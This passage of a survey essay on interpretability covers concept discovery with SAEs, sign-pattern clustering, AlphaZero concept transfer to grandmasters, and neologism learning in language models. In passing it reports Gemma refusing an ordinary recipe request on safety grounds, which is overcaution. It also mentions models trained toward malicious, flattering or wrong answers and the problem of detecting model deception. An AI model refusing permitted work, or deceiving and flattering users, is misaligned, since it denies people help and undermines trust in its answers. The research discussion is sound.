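The form of the measure still affects what the search can find. For $\delta$ to fall below 0.1, a feature's average strength has to drop by at least 2.2. Unless the strengths are rescaled first, a feature that averages only 1 in real images cannot count as suppressed, even if it disappears from the generated ones. Rare or faint concepts are therefore easy to miss. The categories also come from DINOv2 and not from the generators, so the method shows where a generator's output differs from real images in DINOv2's categories. It does not show how the generator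 itself separates concepts.

### How well does the distinction hold up?

The main evidence fits Peng and colleagues' proposal. SAEs did worse on named targets in all three large comparisons of 2025, and the headline, persona and image studies found things nobody had specified. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is a partial exception, since their features steered fairly well toward named tags. Peng and colleagues allow for such exceptions and mention other positive results on known concepts.

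The claim that SAEs are *especially* good at finding unknowns is the weaker half of the proposal, because most of the successful searches didn't compare them with another method. A supervised probe can't be used when there is no category to train on, but other unsupervised methods can. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, propose one that needs no training. They pass each token through a language model on its own and record only whether each entry of its activation is positive or negative. Tokens with similar patterns of signs form groups. The neighbours of "France", for example, split into names for its capital and names of other countries. The method found between 37,000 and 682,000 such groups, depending on the model and on which of its numbers they used.

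The groups separate their own members from random tokens almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.986 or more, but this is weaker evidence than a test on new tokens would be, because the same tokens had defined the groups. The method also starts from the vocabulary, so a concept that no set of single tokens expresses would be hard to find this way. Still, the method shows that an SAE isn't the only way to search without a list of concepts. The results also support the lesson of the modified toy network, because the entries that best detected a concept were almost entirely different from those that best produced it.

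Searches for unknown concepts still rely partly on human categories. Movva and colleagues chose clicks as the outcome, Wang and colleagues chose malicious answers, and Bohacek and colleagues chose differences from real images. Each group used its outcome to pick a few features from thousands. Choosing an outcome imposes less than naming the concept, since it leaves open whether the answer will be surprise, a fictional villain or a bird feeder, but it still determines which features anyone reads about. If the harmful training of GPT-4o also strengthened features that had no effect on how malicious the answers were, the steering step would have excluded them, even if they greatly changed the model in other ways.

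## Can a concept without a human name be studied and used?

Labels cause many of the errors in dictionary learning, as when a direction labeled "references to coffee" turned out to cover coffins, but researchers don't have to label a direction. If they could study and use it without translating it into words they already have, they might keep the network's own categories. The most thorough attempt to do this so far is in chess, where programs have long beaten the best human players and may therefore have concepts that no player has.

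### Contrasting AlphaZero's own lines of play

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could still predict many human chess concepts accurately from its activations. So a network can arrive at familiar categories without learning them from human writing. But a search for known chess concepts can't find the ones that players lack.

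Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for those. They used the fact that AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game before it moves. It follows the continuation, or line, that it rates highest, and the record of the search also contains lines that it rated lower. Schut and colleagues compared the activations along the chosen line, $z_t^+$ at step $t$, with those along a rejected line, $z_t^-$. They then looked for the direction $v$ with the smallest sum of absolute values, $\lVert v \rVert_1$, such that

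$$v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for every step } t$$

Minimising this sum favours directions with few non-zero entries. A list of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a useful answer requires a positive gap between the two sides. Suppose the chosen line has the activations (2, 1) and (3, 1) at two successive positions, and the rejected line has (1, 1) and (1, 2). If the gap has to be at least 1, the smallest solution is $v$ = (1, 0), which gives gaps of 1 and 2. This direction separates the chosen line from the rejected one at both positions, without anyone having to decide whether the first number stands for king safety, open space or something else.

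AlphaZero may also prefer a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, and Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for these cases. They ignored pairs of lines that were about equally good, because the choice might have been arbitrary. They also compared the chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at later moves, which makes it less likely that a single direction mixes unrelated concepts.

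This is a contrastive method, like the ones that find directions for "French" or "sycophancy", but the two sides of the contrast came from AlphaZero's own preferences rather than from people sorting positions by a chess category. A contrastive direction therefore doesn't have to be outside-in. People still chose to contrast good play with worse play, to look for concepts that explain a sequence of moves, and to treat each concept as a direction.

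A weakness of the contrast is that a direction representing only "the player is doing well" could satisfy the inequalities in any position, because every chosen line is better for the player than the rejected one. Contrast-Consistent Search had a similar problem, since properties other than truth satisfied its formula.

### Filters for usefulness and novelty

Schut and colleagues therefore needed ways to discard uninteresting directions. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale used to rank players, chose different moves. Concepts that explain the stronger version's choice probably emerged late in training and are unlikely to be basic.

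They next tested whether another network could learn each concept from prototypes, which were positions where the same direction separated the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. A direction for "doing well" would probably fail here, because its prototypes would differ little from random positions.

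The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They then measured how well $k$ directions from each set could rebuild a concept's direction $v$:

$$\min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{\text{human}} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}} \Big\rVert^2$$

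For example, let $v$ be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the main direction is (1, 0) in human games and (0, 1) in AlphaZero's. The human direction leaves an error of 0.64 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidates, fewer than 20 would pass both filters.

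The score compares games rather than knowledge, and a grandmaster may understand an idea well even if it rarely comes up in games between people. The selection also still depended on human play, because the researchers kept concepts for being unlike it. The concepts they kept therefore don't show what AlphaZero's categories are like in general.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters who took part were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a label for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

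| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. One puzzle shows what they had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move that follows the usual principles. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour helps White, though it looks pointless, because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed and White can later give up the queen for a lasting advantage. With the pawn still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

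A second puzzle for this concept involves quite different moves, including a pawn sacrifice close to White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, but they warn that this description may not capture it fully. The description would also fit many good plans. Still, the grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, so the examples may have conveyed something that the description leaves out.

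The study had only four participants, and its evidence is thin. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But with five concepts showing no gain, the usual standard error across 13 concepts can't be much below 0.3, so the result is less certain than the reported error suggests.

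Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's moves may instead have taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. They consider this less likely for players who search for hidden ideas all the time. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have helped settle the question. The experiments with student networks included this comparison, so the evidence that the concepts can be taught is stronger for networks than for people.

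### Examples, effects and relations

The puzzles characterise a concept by its examples. This avoids a bad label, but examples can mislead in the same way as the excerpts a label is based on. The chess study guards against this by testing people on new examples, although the researchers had selected the positions that all its prototypes came from.

A researcher can also characterise a feature by its effects, by strengthening or suppressing it and recording what changes, without summarising the changes in a phrase. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed a "coffee" feature, the result was more informative than the label. But a list of effects covers only the inputs someone has tried, and a mixed direction such as (2, 1) in the toy network can have a clear effect that comes from only one of its parts.

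A feature's relations to other features can reveal such a mixture. In the toy dictionary with three entries, the third entry at a strength of 2.24 equals the first at 2 plus the second at 1. Someone who had never heard of French or formality could calculate this and suspect that the third entry is a combination. They could not be certain, because the first entry is equally a combination of the other two if negative strengths are allowed. Relations narrow down which features are basic but don't fully settle it.

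Schut and colleagues also used relations, building a graph that links AlphaZero's concepts to known ones according to how strongly they are related and how often they occur together. The concept from the two puzzles has a positive link leading to White's control of space and a negative link leading back from it. Their explanation is that the plan is meant to gain space, which is easier when White has little to begin with. The graph relates an unfamiliar concept to familiar ones without treating it as one of them. However, it relies on human chess terms to locate the concept, so it reduces the need for translation but doesn't remove it.

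### Coining new words

Examples and graphs are awkward to use in conversation. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that followed the sentiment of a text fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write $\text{sentiment}_M$ instead, with the M for "machine", to remind readers that the neuron's category probably differs from the human one. The notation is a sensible precaution, but it still suggests sentiment.

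They also describe a way to teach a language model a new word. The researcher adds a token $w$ with its own embedding $E_w$ (the numbers that represent it at the input), and writes prompts $x$ that contain it, such as "Give me a $w$ answer". Each prompt comes with a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. Training then adjusts the new embedding alone:

$$\min_{E_w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(x_i,\, y_{i,c},\, y_{i,r})$$

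The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the preferred responses become more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The model's other parameters stay fixed, so it behaves as before when the word is absent. As with a contrastive direction, the two sets of responses determine the word's meaning.

The responses can illustrate a human concept, such as an answer of a certain length, or they can come from the model's own choices. In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues had Google's Gemma model write several answers to each question and then score them. The highest-scoring answer was treated as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The resulting word stands for what Gemma rates as good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it had scored lowest. The word had a small effect. By Gemma's own scoring, answers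 averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the request was for "extremely" good ones and 3.2 when it was for the opposite. People chose quality as the thing to score, so the category isn't wholly the model's.

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing language is enough, since people can't understand what they can't describe. They concede that any concept may have a long description, but argue that it would be too clumsy to use. People would struggle to talk about buildings if they had to define a house each time, and they could not form compounds such as "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish that they bring understanding. Hewitt and colleagues agree that being able to refer to a concept is different from knowing what it means.

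### Asking a model what its new word means

A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. It also asked the model to explain each new word in English. To check an explanation, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In these selected results, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples:

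| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

To produce the longer descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions about the word, and a stronger model condensed the answers into a prompt. On average, these descriptions worked nearly as well as the word itself, so its meaning could mostly be put into English. This is not surprising, since people had picked the concepts and already described them in English.

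A description may fail because the model is bad at describing the concept, even when the concept can be described in English. The concept "like" has a simple English description, "Use the word 'like' often", yet the one derived from Gemma's answers achieved only 32%. The gap between a word and its description is therefore not a reliable measure of how much lies beyond language.

When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for one-sentence answers, some of its suggestions were odd, such as "lack". But when they then asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's responses fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Those of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, because they affect models in a way people wouldn't expect. They are a reason for caution about any label written by a language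 model, since the label can consist of ordinary English words and still mean something different to the model than to the person reading it.

Nearly all of these concepts were human ones, so the experiments mainly show that new words can stand for categories people already have. The closest to an exception is a word for answers that Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. People set this criterion, but Gemini determines which answers meet it, much as AlphaZero determined which lines of play were better. Gemma met the criterion 67% of the time when prompted with the new word and 28% when given five examples instead. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for answers that were likely, short and full of numbers, the combined score was 0.48 with new words and 0.39 with examples. A word can therefore help control a property that would be hard to explain, and it can be combined with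 other words. However, the experiments did not show what makes an answer likely for Gemini.

### Is an untranslated concept an interpretation?

Chalmers defines interpreting an AI system as explaining what it does in terms people can understand. By this definition, a feature that predicts a model's behaviour but that nobody understands is useful but doesn't count as an interpretation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an explanation is a compact account of many observations, but a zip file is also compact and doesn't obviously help anyone understand its contents.

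However, people can come to understand terms they don't already have. Chalmers separates explanations for theorists, which may be highly technical, from explanations for everyone else, such as a patient who wants to know the reason for a diagnosis. The grandmasters belong with the theorists. If they did learn AlphaZero's concepts, they understood them before anyone had words for them. But a patient would get little from a set of puzzles that only experts can solve.

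Chalmers's point that active concepts don't reveal a system's beliefs or goals applies whether or not the concepts have names. He proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim, meaning a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and similar states. He regards such states as either active, and found in a network's activations, or inactive, and found in its weights. For example, someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France still has that belief while asleep, when it is inactive. Features and probes read activations, so on this account they would miss an inactive belief or goal, even if people understood the features well.

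The chess study shows how a concept differs from a goal. Schut and colleagues allowed for plans that increase a concept and plans that avoid increasing it, so a person who knew only that the concept was present in a position could not tell which kind of plan AlphaZero was following. The lines from AlphaZero's search show which kind it was, but a language model has no such built-in record of the continuations it has compared.

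Chalmers explains the wider problem using the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined working out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from physical facts alone. Lewis wanted to describe their content both as Karl would express it and as we would. Unnamed features offer at best the first kind of description. To judge whether a model is deceiving its users, people also need the second kind, because "deceive" is their word and they will act on the answer. An unnamed feature could still be evidence, for example if suppressing it stopped a model from giving false answers that it could otherwise correct. But someone would have to use the human category to recognise those answers as deceptive.

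Chalmers accepts that the human terms may also change. The more general notions he suggests apply even to a thermostat, which represents one temperature and aims at another. So his view rules out leaving a system's states permanently untranslated, but not learning new categories from it.

It is unknown whether people can always learn concepts that have no human name. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let a network handle new cases, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. The grandmasters' results give the conjecture some support, but only for concepts that had already passed a test of whether they could be taught. That test removed nearly all the candidates, and the study doesn't show how many of the rejected ones were useless and how many were real concepts that were too hard to teach.
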